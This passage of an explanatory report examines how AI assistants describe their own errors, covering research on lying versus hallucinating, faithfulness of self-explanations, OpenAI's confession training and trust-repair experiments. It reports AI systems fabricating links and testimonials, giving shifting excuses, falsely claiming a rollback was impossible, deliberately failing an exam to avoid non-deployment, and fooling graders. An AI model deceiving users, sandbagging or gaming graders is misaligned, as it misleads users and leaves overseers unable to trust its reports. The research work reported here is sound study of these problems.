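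*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that a model's internal signals mainly reflect whether it is recalling something it learned, not whether the result is true. When a false answer comes from a strong association in the training data, the model processes it much as it processes a correct one. A test based on these signals would therefore miss some errors, but that fits the definition of lying fairly well, because a sincere mistake should look sincere internally. Few users could run the test anyway, since it requires access to the model's internal activity.

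### Reflex, role play and intention

Even a knowing falsehood isn't a lie in the full sense until there is evidence of a purpose. Smith and colleagues compare models with animals. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators by instinct. A dog may whine at the door as if it needs the toilet and then play in the garden, perhaps because whining has worked before and without any idea of what its owner believes. They suggest testing this by watching what the dog does when the owner is plainly sceptical. If it keeps whining, it has probably learned a habit.

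A developer could similarly test an agent that denies a deletion by checking whether it still denies it when the user has pasted in the log. If the agent admits the deletion only to users who already know about it, its answer depends on what the user knows, which would be some evidence that it aims to mislead. An agent that denies everything to everyone may only have a habit of denial.

By this standard o3's story about the prime number looks bad, since the model changed its excuse each time the user objected. But a model playing an embarrassed programmer would also change its excuses. Smith and colleagues consider it unclear whether role play counts as strategic deception when a prompt sets up the role. Nobody had asked o3 to play a programmer with a laptop, and the user wanted a prime number. Role play may explain the false statement, but it doesn't make the statement more honest towards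 the user.

A confession wouldn't settle the question either. OpenAI has trained a version of GPT-5 to report its own misbehaviour. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes this approach as an early proof of concept. In the five hallucination tests reported in *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, the model hallucinated and admitted it in 39.2% of cases, and hallucinated without admitting it in only 2.9%. But in another 11% it confessed to a hallucination that hadn't happened, which is about a fifth of the cases in which it hadn't hallucinated. If "I lied" is anything like these confessions, an assistant may write it about an honest error.

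### When "hallucinated" is too kind

Saying "hallucinated" for every false statement, as some people would to avoid these difficulties, can mislead readers about what happened. Pantsar and Fabry argue that the word also has problems as a metaphor. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) observes that people often conflate hallucinating with lying, and reserves "lying" for false answers that a model gives when it knows the truth and has some incentive to say otherwise.

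The clearest example dates from 2024, when researchers asked OpenAI's o1-preview for a brownie recipe with online references. According to The Verge's *OpenAI's new model is better at reasoning and, occasionally, deceiving*, the model acknowledged in its reasoning that it couldn't access web addresses, but it supplied plausible links anyway without telling the user. "It hallucinated the links" wrongly suggests that the model had no indication they were invented. It's unclear whether the model meant to deceive anyone, since it may only have been filling in the format the user had asked for. "I gave you links although I couldn't look anything up" would have been accurate either way.

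In other cases, there is evidence that a false claim had a purpose, but no admission that the model knew it was false. In AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, AI agents sending promotional emails claimed that many teachers were already using their product, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet added invented testimonials and usage figures. Its reasoning included only the note "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance". This shows what the figures were for, but not that the model was treating them as false. "Hallucinated" still seems too mild, because invented praise in a sales email benefits the sender, unlike a wrong date in a history answer. In the same setting, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote seven truthful emails.

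People can also be too quick to describe an error as deception. Mowshowitz's *o3 Is a Lying Liar* quotes a user who complained that o3 "tries to sneak fabricated info into my email drafts". "Sneak" implies a plan, and a false sentence in a draft doesn't show one. Simhi and colleagues use "dishonest" for any answer that conflicts with what a model knows. Their trivia questions gave the models no reason to mislead anyone, so those errors look more like slips of the tongue. Calling them dishonest would leave no separate word for o1-preview's links.

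### The words and their alternatives

An assistant can often describe its mistake more exactly than a psychological term would, usually without using more words. Each of the example alternatives below would be honest only where it fits the facts.

| Word | What it claims | When it holds | A more exact alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I forgot" | The assistant had the information and no longer has it | The software cut the text or left it out of a summary, and something shows this | "Your instruction isn't in the text I can see now." |
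| "I forgot to" | It had the information but didn't act on it | The text was in the context window at the time | "I had your instruction and didn't follow it." |
| "I remember" | It has kept the information since it first received it | The original text or a saved note is still available to it | "Your last message repeats the instruction. I can't see the original." |
| "I misremembered" | It learned the fact in training and recalled it wrongly | It consistently gives the right answer to neutral versions of the question | "I answered without a source, and the answer was wrong." |
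| "I misread" | The document had the right answer | The document says something different from the reply | "The lease says 30 days. I wrote 60." |
| "I mistyped it" | It had the right text and wrote something else | The right text appears earlier in the log | "The command contains the wrong folder name." |
| "I hallucinated" | It wrote something false with no sign that it was false | Nothing in its context or reasoning contradicted the statement | "I can't find any source for this citation." |
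| "I lied" | It said what it believed false so that the user would believe it | The log, its reasoning or its internal activity contradicts the statement, and there is evidence of a purpose | "I told you the tests had passed. The output I had showed two failures." |
| "I panicked" | An emotional state caused the mistake | A measurement from the time of the mistake shows such a state affecting the action | "The search returned nothing, and I then ran a delete command." |

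## Whether a model can know why it made a mistake

An assistant that explains a mistake by saying "I panicked" or "the instruction had dropped out of my context window" is naming a cause that it may or may not be able to know. Researchers can test this more easily with language models than with people, because they can rerun the same model with one thing changed or measure its internal activity while it works.

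### Explanations of things that never happened

In a post reproduced by LatestLY, Jason Lemkin wrote that Replit's agent had called a rollback "impossible in this case" and said it had destroyed every version of the database, but that "the rollback did work". The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback as discarding "any database changes" made since an earlier checkpoint, although the guide also referred to the "development environment", which might not include a live database. According to Fortune, Lemkin suspected that the agent had either made up its answer or not known what recovery options it had.

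Running on Replit didn't give the agent inside information about it. A model's information about the product around it comes from its training text and whatever the developer puts into its context window, and both may leave out a particular feature. Something similar happened in August 2025, when X suspended the account of its own chatbot, Grok. According to VICE, when users asked why, Grok answered that it had been banned for hate speech after accusing Israel and the United States of genocide. Elon Musk called the suspension a "dumb error" and said that Grok "doesn't actually know why it was suspended". Musk was not neutral, but Grok probably had no information about how X had reached the decision.

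A chatbot can also explain a mistake it never made. Janelle Shane, who writes AI Weirdness, told ChatGPT in a new conversation that it had urged a startup to hire a giraffe as chief executive, and asked for an explanation. ChatGPT replied that it had relied too much on charisma and "a commanding physical presence". It blamed its supposed advice to trade a cow for three beans on a possible "subconscious bias toward narrative archetypes".

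ChatGPT may just have been joining in an obvious joke, so Shane also tried a mundane case. She complained that it had told her to plant her radishes too late. It had never told her this, but it gave an explanation that a gardener would find believable. It said it had given generic timing for after the last frost, which suits tomatoes or beans better.

Shane's examples show that a model can give a specific, sensible explanation for a mistake it never made, so those qualities aren't evidence that an explanation is right. The examples don't prove that explanations of real mistakes are false, since an agent can draw on the record of its current session. A user could try the same test on an agent by asking why it ran a command that isn't in the log. If it gives a reason anyway, its reasons for the commands that are in the log deserve less trust.

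### How Claude added 36 and 59

Researchers can sometimes compare a model's explanation with what happened inside it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes one such comparison, using Claude 3.5 Haiku and the sum 36 + 59.

They found two paths working in parallel. One estimates the sum, and the other works out its last digit. Suppose the first path puts the sum between 88 and 97. The second path gets a final 5 from the 6 and the 9. Only one number in that range ends in 5, so the answer is 95.

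When someone asks Claude how it added 36 and 59 to get 95, it describes the schoolbook method rather than the one it used: add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. Anthropic suggests this is because Claude learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people wrote, but had to develop its own method for doing arithmetic in its head.

This mismatch did no harm, because 95 is correct. But suppose Claude had answered 85 because its rough estimate came out ten too low. Claude might well say that it forgot to carry the 1, which is probably what a child who got 85 would have done. That explanation would be wrong, even though it is purely mechanistic, because Claude had no carrying to forget. A teacher who believed it would set Claude exercises on carrying.

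Some of Claude's explanations were faithful, though a user would see little difference between those and the unfaithful ones. When Claude needed the square root of 0.64, it wrote out its steps, and the researchers found that the model had internally represented the intermediate step, the square root of 64. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that the researchers could find no trace of.

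The researchers also traced one cause of invented answers. Claude declines to answer by default, and recognizing a well-known name, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, switches this default off. If Claude recognizes a name but knows nothing else about the person, the default can still switch off, and Claude then makes something up. The researchers produced this error on purpose by activating the recognition for an unknown name, "Michael Batkin", which made Claude answer that he plays chess. So a mistake can have a true mechanistic explanation, roughly "I recognized the name but had no facts to go with it". The researchers established this explanation by changing the model's internal activity, which an assistant in a chat can't do to itself.

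Anthropic warned that its method captured only a fraction of the model's computation even on short prompts, and that some of what it showed might be a by-product of the tools. People needed several hours to understand the results for a prompt of a few dozen words, so nobody could have used the method to explain a long coding session.

### A model that named its own stereotyping

We might expect an assistant that diagnoses its own mistakes well to make fewer of them. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) compared how well models diagnose their mistakes with how often they make them. Three students, aged 17, 28 and 45, had answered the questions "What is happiness? Are you happy?" by hand on a biology exam, and Lee asked six models to match each answer to its writer's age and gender. The 17-year-old wrote the most formal answer, which calls happiness a concept with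 numerous interpretations, while the 45-year-old wanted season tickets for ice hockey.

In 603 sessions, Lee then revealed the right answers and asked the model what had led to its choices. DeepSeek V4 was by far the most self-critical. It used some form of the word "stereotype" in 68 of its 114 explanations and began 108 of them by thanking the user. But when the models saw the three answers without any background, DeepSeek had the lowest accuracy of the six (23%, compared with 33% for guessing) and the highest average confidence (88%). Claude Fable 5 got 94% right with an average confidence of 67%, and mentioned stereotyping in 18 of 96 explanations.

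Lee concludes that a model's after-the-fact explanations are better read as "a genre of plausible text generation" than as a record of how it made its judgment. One model's higher number of mistakes can't fully explain why it used the word more often, because Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o made nearly as many mistakes but used it in only 5 of 113 and 2 of 114 explanations, respectively.

A better objection is that DeepSeek's diagnosis may have been correct. It had assigned the teenager's formal answer to an adult in 90% of trials, and "I stereotyped" is a fair description of that. But the model had its own choices and the right answers when it gave this diagnosis, and anyone who compared the two could have said the same. The explanation could therefore be true even if the model had no special knowledge of itself.

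The study is also small. Lee used three short English texts on one topic, and chose them because they go against the stereotype. A program counted the word, and no second person checked whether DeepSeek was always using it about itself. Each session started afresh, so DeepSeek had no chance to apply what it had said. Lee didn't test whether the diagnosis changes a model's next answer, but suggests doing so by showing the model the texts again in a new order after the reveal.

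The confidence scores are self-reports too. For five of the six models, confidence was either unrelated to being right or higher when the model was wrong. For Claude Fable 5, confidence was weakly correlated with being right. An agent that explains a deletion by writing "I was sure the folder was empty" is also reporting its own confidence, and that reported confidence may depend more on which model is writing than on what was in the folder.

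### A reset button that reset nothing

Perhaps models do better when they report their state during a task, since they don't have to reconstruct it afterward. Szeider (2026) tested this in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* with four models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1. Each model had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt and gave a new reason each time. With every action, the model also had to describe its current state in a few words and rate how unpleasant it was, from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress).

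Some runs included a tool described as clearing built-up strain and returning the model to a neutral state. The tool only returned a message saying that the reset was complete. The task remained impossible after the reset, and none of the study's 200 runs succeeded. A report that tracked the task should therefore have stayed the same after the reset.

After a model used a tool with a soothing description, its rating fell by an average of 1.17 points. In one example, Opus went from "frustrated" and a rating of 5 to "cautiously optimistic" and a rating of 3. A tool that only checked the system's status had much less effect, and none on Opus. When Szeider kept the soothing description but made the tool's reply plainer, the ratings fell just as far, so the description alone was enough to lower them. For two of the four models, the effect persisted even when they were explicitly told to treat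 such language as cosmetic and report only on whether submissions were succeeding.

Szeider allows for two interpretations. The models may have written what the description suggested, or the description may have changed something inside them, which they then reported accurately. The second is plausible, since Sofroniew and colleagues found that Claude's emotion vectors respond to the text it is reading. But even an accurate report of an agent's "frustration" is a poor guide for a developer to what is going wrong if the frustration rises and falls with the wording of the agent's tools while the task stays stuck. Szeider studied reports that the software required, and a model's unprompted remarks might follow a different pattern.

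### What a model could look back at

A model explains its answers by the same process that produced them. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue that the model has no access to information about how that process went. They add that models tend to agree with users, which makes an explanation more likely to match what the user already believes.

A model may have some access to why it made a mistake. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026), by four OpenAI researchers, points out that when a model looks back at its own answer, its attention mechanism draws on the activations it computed for the earlier text. These can contain reasoning that the model never wrote down. An agent explaining why it ran a delete command could therefore have more to go on than a person or a different model reading the log. The researchers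 say they are still curious about how much this improves a model's account.

These activations don't list the model's motives, though, and a model with access to them may still write what a person would have written, as Claude did when it described carrying. The model presumably also loses this advantage once compaction has replaced the original text with a summary. Experiments are needed to find out whether models use this access and whether training can make them use it more.

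### Explanations that help predict behaviour

The best evidence in favour of self-explanations comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026). Its premise is that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. For example, a model reads a patient's details, decides whether the patient has heart disease and explains its decision. A second model then predicts what the first will decide about a slightly different patient, once without the explanation and once with it. If the decision depended on the patient's age, an explanation that mentions age should improve the prediction.

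Since easy predictions leave little room for improvement, they measured the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the observer's predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 30%, because the explanation added 9 of the 30 missing percentage points. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, the gains ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. For the best models, explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions.

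Some explanations made predictions worse. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five observers predicted wrongly after reading the explanation. In one scenario, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It stayed on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved, so that principle can't have determined its choice.

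Part of the gain might come from the explanations being sensible, whichever model writes them. To check, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The drop suggests that the models had some information about themselves that the others lacked. But for the GPT-5 models the gain went from 35.9% to 31.7%, so explanations from other families still produced nearly nine tenths of it.

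That matters for mistakes in particular because an outsider can usually guess why a model did something reasonable, but is likely to guess worse after a strange deletion. The user then has to rely more on what the model can add, which in these tests was a few points. Mayne and colleagues didn't report results for mistakes alone, and their questions had two possible answers, which makes them very different from a long session with a coding agent. They also caution that an average gain may not be enough assurance where safety is at stake.

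### Training models to answer "what if"

Models explain themselves much better after training on the right examples. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave the small open model Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions that ended with a line such as "Hint: A" and asked it whether its answer would change without the hint, and to what. They could check its prediction by removing the hint and running the model again.

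Before training, Qwen got this completely right 8.9% of the time. It predicted a change in only 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had chosen questions so that about half the answers changed. After training on examples of its own behaviour, it was right 83.4% of the time. A Llama model of similar size, trained on the same examples of Qwen's behaviour, was right 58.1% of the time. Qwen's higher score suggests that it was using something in its own processing.

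The explanations used in this training describe the model as it was beforehand, but training changes the model, so it might learn to explain its old behaviour accurately but not its new behaviour. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found in *Introspective Coupling* that this needn't happen. They trained Qwen on explanations of its original behaviour and added a penalty for behaving differently from before, but its behaviour still drifted somewhat. Where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, Qwen's explanation matched the new behaviour 79% of the time for questions with hints, 82% for judgements of Reddit users' conduct, and 63% for whether it would refuse a request.

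Nobody had shown Qwen explanations of its new behaviour, so it can't simply have been repeating what it had learned. Guo and colleagues also altered its internal activity at many points, and the alterations that changed its answer tended to change its explanation too (a correlation of 0.89). When they left out the penalty, its behaviour drifted further and its explanations fitted the old behaviour better than the new. They don't claim that the model is aware of its own thinking.

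A developer could apply the same method to mistakes. For example, they could ask the agent that overwrote the customer file what it would have done if the folder had been named "live", then rerun the task with that name and compare the result with its answer. With enough such cases, the developer could train the agent to answer accurately. In these experiments, however, the researchers chose which part of the input to ask about. After a real mistake, the developer may not know whether to ask about the folder's name, an error message or an instruction from an hour earlier.

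### OpenAI's confessions

OpenAI's confession training doesn't need anyone to know the right answer in advance. As OpenAI describes it, the process has five steps:

1. The model answers a user's request, and a grader scores the answer in the usual way, for correctness, style, safety and so on.
2. A system message asks the model for a confession about that answer.
3. The model lists every instruction it should have followed, stated or implied. It assesses whether it followed each one and notes anything it was unsure about.
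4. A second grader scores only the confession, for honesty and completeness.
5. That score counts only towards the confession. Admitting a violation never lowers the score for the original answer.

In one example, a user asked for a letter from a famous chef, with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, but the real counts were different. It wrote in its confession that it had failed this requirement and that the first sentence didn't seem to have 12 words.

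The second grader can be fooled too, so it isn't obvious why the model wouldn't lie again. Barak and colleagues give the example of a model that has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of tricking the grader with a fake solution, so cheating earns more reward on average. To confess, the model only has to show how it cheated, which is easy to describe and verify. If the grader accepts a true confession more than half the time, honesty earns more than another trick. OpenAI tested this by deliberately using a grader that was bad at counting words. The model learned to fool it with false counts, but its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it admitted nearly every violation.

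Across tests meant to provoke misbehaviour, the false-negative rate was 4.4%. OpenAI defines false negatives as cases in which the model broke an instruction and didn't confess. This makes the figure a share of all answers, so the share of violations the model didn't confess must be higher. If the model had misbehaved in half of its answers, it would have failed to confess about 9% of its violations.

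It's also unclear how much of this is honesty. When Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a later round of training, the main change was that the model stated outright that it had failed, where earlier it had often been unsure whether the bad behaviour had occurred. The model may simply have been checking more thoroughly, which is useful but wouldn't necessarily help with deliberate concealment.

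Nearly all the missed violations came from ambiguous instructions or from the model not realizing that it had made a mistake. This limits the use of confessions for ordinary errors, because an agent that still mistakes a customer file for test data does not know it has anything to confess. OpenAI adds that the experiments were small, that confessions reveal bad behaviour without preventing it, and that the method is not yet reliable enough. A model may also answer honestly about everything on its list but leave out a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

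### Reporting what happened and reporting why

Confessions work best when the model can check its answer against the instructions. To admit that a sentence has the wrong number of words, it only has to count them again. It doesn't need to know what led it to write the sentence.

One of OpenAI's tests distinguishes admitting a wrong answer from giving the reason for it. The model took an exam after learning that OpenAI wouldn't deploy it if it scored above 50%, and it sometimes gave wrong answers on purpose. Its confessions on this test appeared to get worse with training. When Barak and colleagues read them, they found that in most of the supposed failures the model had admitted to submitting wrong answers but hadn't said that it did so to stay under the limit.

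The researchers found a similar weakness when they gave confessions to a monitor, a system that looks for problems in a model's behaviour. Some of their tests checked whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer, which is a question about causes. In many of these, a monitor that read confessions did worse than one that read the model's written reasoning. OpenAI makes a similar distinction between confessions, which focus on whether the model broke an instruction, and written reasoning, which can show how the model reached its answer.

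This doesn't put every "why" out of reach. Qwen's training shows that a model can learn to say how its answer depended on a hint, and the gains that Mayne and colleagues measured show that even ordinary explanations carry some information. But the evidence for reports of actions is much better, and a user can check them without rerunning anything. What an assistant can be expected to know therefore depends on the question:

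| The user asks | What the assistant can draw on | How to check the answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Which commands did you run?" | The session, if it is still in the context window | Read the log |
| "Which of my instructions did you break?" | Your instructions and its own commands, compared with each other | Compare them yourself |
| "Can I undo this?" | Training text about the product, and any documentation it can open | Read the documentation, or try a restore on a copy |
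| "Would you have done it if the folder had been named 'live'?" | Perhaps its own processing, especially after training on such questions | Rename the folder in a copy and run the agent again |
| "Why did you do it?" | Any reasoning still in the context window, and the ways people usually explain such mistakes | Test each suspected cause separately, or measure the model's internal activity |

An assistant can answer the last question. Herrewijnen and colleagues think people should evaluate a model's explanations as arguments, and after a mistake that means treating them as guesses about where to look. "I overwrote the customer file. The folder's name may have misled me, and you could test that by renaming it" gives the developer a fact, a possible cause and a way to check it. "I panicked" and "my context window was overloaded" give only a cause.

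## How users react to apologies and explanations after an error

A developer whose agent has deleted a customer's files presumably wants the agent to explain the error accurately, but also wants to keep the customer. Researchers use "trust repair" to mean what a person or system says or does to win back trust after a failure. In a typical experiment, they stage an error, vary the message that follows, and ask people which message they prefer or how much they now trust the system. A few also check whether people keep using the system, or whether they have stopped believing something false. These measures can give different results, since people may like an apology that leaves them with a wrong idea of what happened.

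Apologies and explanations seem to have only a small effect on users' trust after an error. The University of Michigan School of Information's *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* reports on a meta-analysis of 22 robot experiments with 3,763 participants. Apologies and explanations worked best, but attempts to repair trust were only slightly better than no attempt.

### What goes into an apology

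*AI Apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024) reviews research on apologies by AI systems published from 2020 to 2023 and lists twelve components of an apology, drawn from work on human apologies. In its example, a café server looks at a phone and spills coffee over a customer's book. The components include saying "sorry", explaining about the phone, admitting that looking at it was irresponsible, expressing regret, promising to keep the phone away, offering to replace the book, and replacing it. Experiments often change several components at once, which makes it hard to know which one people responded to.

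Harland and colleagues think an apology can comfort the recipient, show that the offender accepts the rules, and convey information, though the information can make the apology less comforting. They define "overtrust" as trusting a system so much that it puts the user at risk, and "undertrust" as trusting it too little to use it. Someone who overtrusts an agent should trust it less after it apologizes, so an apology can succeed even when the trust rating falls.

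### Three apologies for three errors

*Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025) examined which chatbot apologies people prefer. Magnus and his two co-authors, who argue that chatbots can't really apologize, also worked on the study. In it, 162 people saw conversations in which a chatbot made a mistake and a user called Alice objected. Participants then chose between two apologies. The rote apology was only "I'm sorry", the explanatory one added a cause, and the empathic one added the harm to Alice. The correction after the apology was always the same.

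| The chatbot's error | Explanatory apology | Empathic apology | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| It gave a booking time in the wrong time zone | "It looks like I didn't account for the time zone difference" | "this mix-up might have caused some confusion and inconvenience" | Explanatory, then empathic, then rote |
| It suggested nursing or teaching to Alice, who wanted engineering | "My biased assumption … conforms to historical stereotypes", which it traced to its training set | "making a biased recommendation can limit people's choice in unfair ways" | Empathic, with no clear difference between the other two |
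| It invented a citation | "I generate responses based on patterns in my training data without realtime verification" | "inaccurate citations can lead to frustrations in research, wasted time" | None clear |

Across all 1,326 choices, participants preferred explanatory apologies most and rote ones least. For the invented citation, they showed no statistically significant preference. The closest was for the explanation over a bare "I'm sorry", with a p-value of 0.040, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 4% of the time. Ashktorab and colleagues required a value below about 0.017 because they were making three comparisons.

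The explanations mix several kinds of wording, so the overall result doesn't necessarily favor mechanistic wording. "My biased assumption" is psychological, but the same sentence also mentions the training set, which is mechanistic. "I didn't account for the time zone difference" is close to a record-based report. Only the explanation of the invented citation is mechanistic throughout, and people showed no clear preference for it. The errors also differed, so people may not dislike mechanistic wording in general. Perhaps they didn't favor this explanation because it would fit any mistake the chatbot could make.

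People's reasons were also mixed. About half of those who picked an explanation said they appreciated it, and 16% said it showed humanlike empathy, although it was supposed to be the less emotional option. Among people who rejected an explanation, 12% said it made excuses or shifted the blame. In the bias case, some saw the remark about the training set as an attempt to avoid responsibility. That remark might well have been true, so an accurate explanation can still sound evasive if the assistant doesn't first take responsibility for what it did.

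The study measured which apology people preferred, and preference is weak evidence of whether they understood the error. After explaining that it writes citations without verifying them, the chatbot immediately gave Alice another citation, which by its own account it hadn't verified either. A reader who took the explanation seriously would have looked up the second paper before using it, but in the script Alice replied "Yes, that sounds right. Thank you!" and was equally satisfied after every other apology.

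### Apologies against technical explanations

Konopka and Wiesche came closer to comparing humanlike with mechanistic messages. TU Dortmund's *Publication of a Study on AI Explainability and Trust Repair* describes their experiment, in which 261 people used a chat assistant that made a simulated mistake. The university's examples of humanlike replies are "I apologize for my mistake. You're right" and a request that the user point out the error. The technical replies were either alternatives to click on or a list of numbers such as "Jeans: +0.78" and "Cap: -0.13", which presumably showed how much each word had influenced the assistant's interpretation of the request.

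Both kinds of reply restored trust to a similar degree, but significantly more people kept using the assistant after the technical ones. The conference paper *Can “AI” Repair Trust?* (Konopka and Wiesche, 2025) adds that the apology, the numbers and the alternatives each raised trust compared with no repair, while asking the user to find the error didn't. A plausible reason is that people who have just been misunderstood don't want more work.

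The result is some evidence against apologizing by default, but weaker evidence against psychological wording. "I apologize for my mistake" doesn't give a cause, so the experiment didn't test explanations like "I misremembered". People may also have stayed because the set of alternatives gave them something to do next, whatever they thought of the tone.

Emotional wording did matter in the experiment reported in *Trust repair in human-agent teams* (2021). An agent let its human partner down and then offered an explanation, an expression of regret, both or neither. Trust recovered significantly only when the agent expressed regret, and it recovered more when the agent also explained itself. This result counts against avoiding all humanlike wording. It supports adding a short "I'm sorry" to the facts, but not a psychological story about the cause.

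Two experiments with language models suggest that acknowledging a mistake and then getting things right matters more than which kind of message users receive. In *Evaluation of Failure Communication Strategies for Trust Repair in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), people built LEGO cars with instructions from a chat assistant. They trusted it more if it told them about its mistakes than if it made no attempt to repair trust, and telling them early tended to work better. In *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering From Large Language Model Trust Violations*, 68 people saw a model answer 20 trivia questions and get the third one wrong. One group then received confidence scores, another an explanation of what the system could do, and the third a chance to give feedback. Trust dropped after the error and recovered over the later questions in much the same way in all three groups.

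### Should the assistant blame itself?

Psychological explanations usually put the cause inside the assistant. Kim and Song (2021), in *How should intelligent agents apologize to restore trust?*, tested whether that helps. They had 193 people make 40 investment choices in a stock market game with advice from an AI agent. After the agent had damaged their trust, it apologized and blamed either itself or an outside cause. Trust recovered better when a humanlike agent blamed itself and when a machinelike agent blamed an outside cause.

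One explanation is that people expect an assistant that talks like a person to admit its mistakes as a person should. Consistent with this, in *Owning Mistakes Sincerely* (2022), a small study of 37 people, participants rated voice assistants that sincerely accepted blame as more intelligent and likeable than those that shifted it. But in *I believe AI can learn from the error or can it not* (2023), where 150 people played an investment game, trust fell less overall when the agent blamed an outside cause.

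An assistant can attribute an error to an internal cause without describing it in psychological terms. Ashktorab and colleagues mention earlier work in which a robot kept people's trust better by citing a failure in one of its own modules than by shifting the blame. An assistant could similarly say, "My search tool returned an old file, and I didn't check the date," which accepts responsibility without mentioning panic or carelessness.

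A warehouse experiment at the University of Michigan tested something even closer to a record-based report. People worked with a robot that sometimes picked up the wrong box. The University of Michigan School of Information's *Robots who goof* gives the four replies:

- Apology: "I'm sorry I got the wrong box"
- Denial: "I picked the correct box so something else must have gone wrong"
- Explanation: "I see that was the wrong serial number"
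- Promise: "I'll do better next time and get the right box"

The explanation improved people's view of the robot's integrity most, whether the robot looked like a person or a machine. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (Esterwood, 2023) defines integrity as how honest and principled people think the robot is, as distinct from ability (how competent it seems) and benevolence (whether it seems to act for others rather than itself). The explanation, "I see that was the wrong serial number," expresses no remorse and gives little of the cause, but it identifies the error so that the person can check it against the number on the display.

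Esterwood found that after three mistakes, no reply had fully restored people's view of the robot's ability or integrity, and that denials were consistently the least effective. The humanlike robot also seemed less honest than the machinelike one when it gave the same apologies, denials or promises. Kim and Song's humanlike agent did best when it blamed itself. The two results don't strictly conflict, but together they give a developer little reason to assume that a more human manner will help.

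A developer can't have an agent always give the cause that users like best, because an agent whose error had no outside cause would have to invent one. When an error has several causes, as in the PocketOS case, the agent should mention them all, not just the most acceptable one.

### Why admitting a lie can cost more trust

People forgive mistakes less easily when they involve a choice. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025) had people follow a virtual partner that was supposed to warn them of danger during a simulated military mission. After they ran into a hazard, the partner explained either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had put the mission first and taken the fastest route despite the risk. Explaining the failure as an error repaired the partner's perceived ability, benevolence and integrity, while explaining it as a choice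 repaired only its perceived ability. It made no difference whether the partner was a robot or a virtual human.

In a driving simulation that Kantwon Rogers, Reiden Webber and Ayanna Howard reported in 2023, a robot lied to the driver and later apologized. A bare "I am sorry", with no admission of the lie, restored trust better than apologies that admitted it. Part of the explanation is that people tend to assume false information from a machine is a malfunction, and a vague apology leaves that assumption in place. "I am sorry that I deceived you" reveals that the robot is able and willing to deceive, which is worse than a malfunction. The honest apology loses trust because this information is true and important to the driver.

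Much milder wording could cause the same problem. When an agent has ignored an instruction that was still in its context window, "I had your instruction and didn't follow it" is more accurate than "I forgot", but sounds more like a choice. If people react as they did to the virtual partner, they will trust the agent more when it says "I forgot". Kox and colleagues didn't test these sentences, but a developer who trained an assistant on users' trust ratings could teach it to describe every error as a slip, including those that most need someone's attention.

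A full confession, by contrast, can make users lose too much trust. The PocketOS agent wrote "I violated every principle I was given," which suggests a deliberate breach, but it may only have misjudged what the volume was for.

### When the chatbot corrects itself

In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) used seven-point scales to measure whether people stopped believing a false statement and how much they trusted the chatbot that had made it. A friendly chatbot called Drew made small talk with participants and then told them something false about health, for instance that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. After more small talk, the participants got a correction from Drew, from a webpage, or from an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry.

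| Who corrected the error | Average fall in false belief | Drew's trustworthiness afterwards | Drew's expertise afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 2.79 | 5.59 | 5.52 |
| Dr. Kerry | 3.00 | 4.79 | 4.72 |
| A webpage | 2.61 | 4.76 | 4.78 |

The differences in belief were small enough to be due to chance, so all three corrections worked about equally well. Drew seemed significantly more trustworthy and expert to people who got the correction from Drew itself.

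Sen and Lee recruited 120 people, 40 per group, but their statistics imply that they analysed only 102. They report the comparison of the three groups as F(2, 99), where the second number is the number of participants minus the number of groups. With 120 participants, it would have been 117. The correlations they report also fit groups of 33, 33 and 36. Losing 18 people could matter if those most annoyed with Drew were more likely to be missing, especially if more of them were missing from one group than another.

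The researchers conclude that Drew's self-correction fixed the error without damaging its credibility. The scores don't quite establish that, because participants rated Drew's trustworthiness only at the end. Their trust may have fallen in every group, but least when Drew corrected itself. Some people in that group said they hadn't fully regained their trust.

The experiment varied who gave the correction and left its wording to future research, so it doesn't show whether Drew should have written "I misremembered" or "that statement was wrong". It does suggest that an assistant can benefit from raising its own mistakes. People thought worse of the chatbot when somebody else reported the error, though developers may worry that admitting one will drive users away. One participant in the Dr. Kerry group decided that Drew had been friendly "to cover up the fact that they wanted to lie to me".

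Rapport also made some difference. When Drew corrected itself, people who had told it more about themselves tended to change their belief more (a correlation of 0.38). There was almost no such link when the correction came from Dr. Kerry or the webpage. Sen and Lee therefore recommend building a social connection before errors occur. This is risky for an assistant that doesn't notice most of its errors, because the same friendliness may have helped people believe the false statement. One participant thought Drew seemed credible "because he was so pleasant".

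### A vague admission can work as well as a specific one

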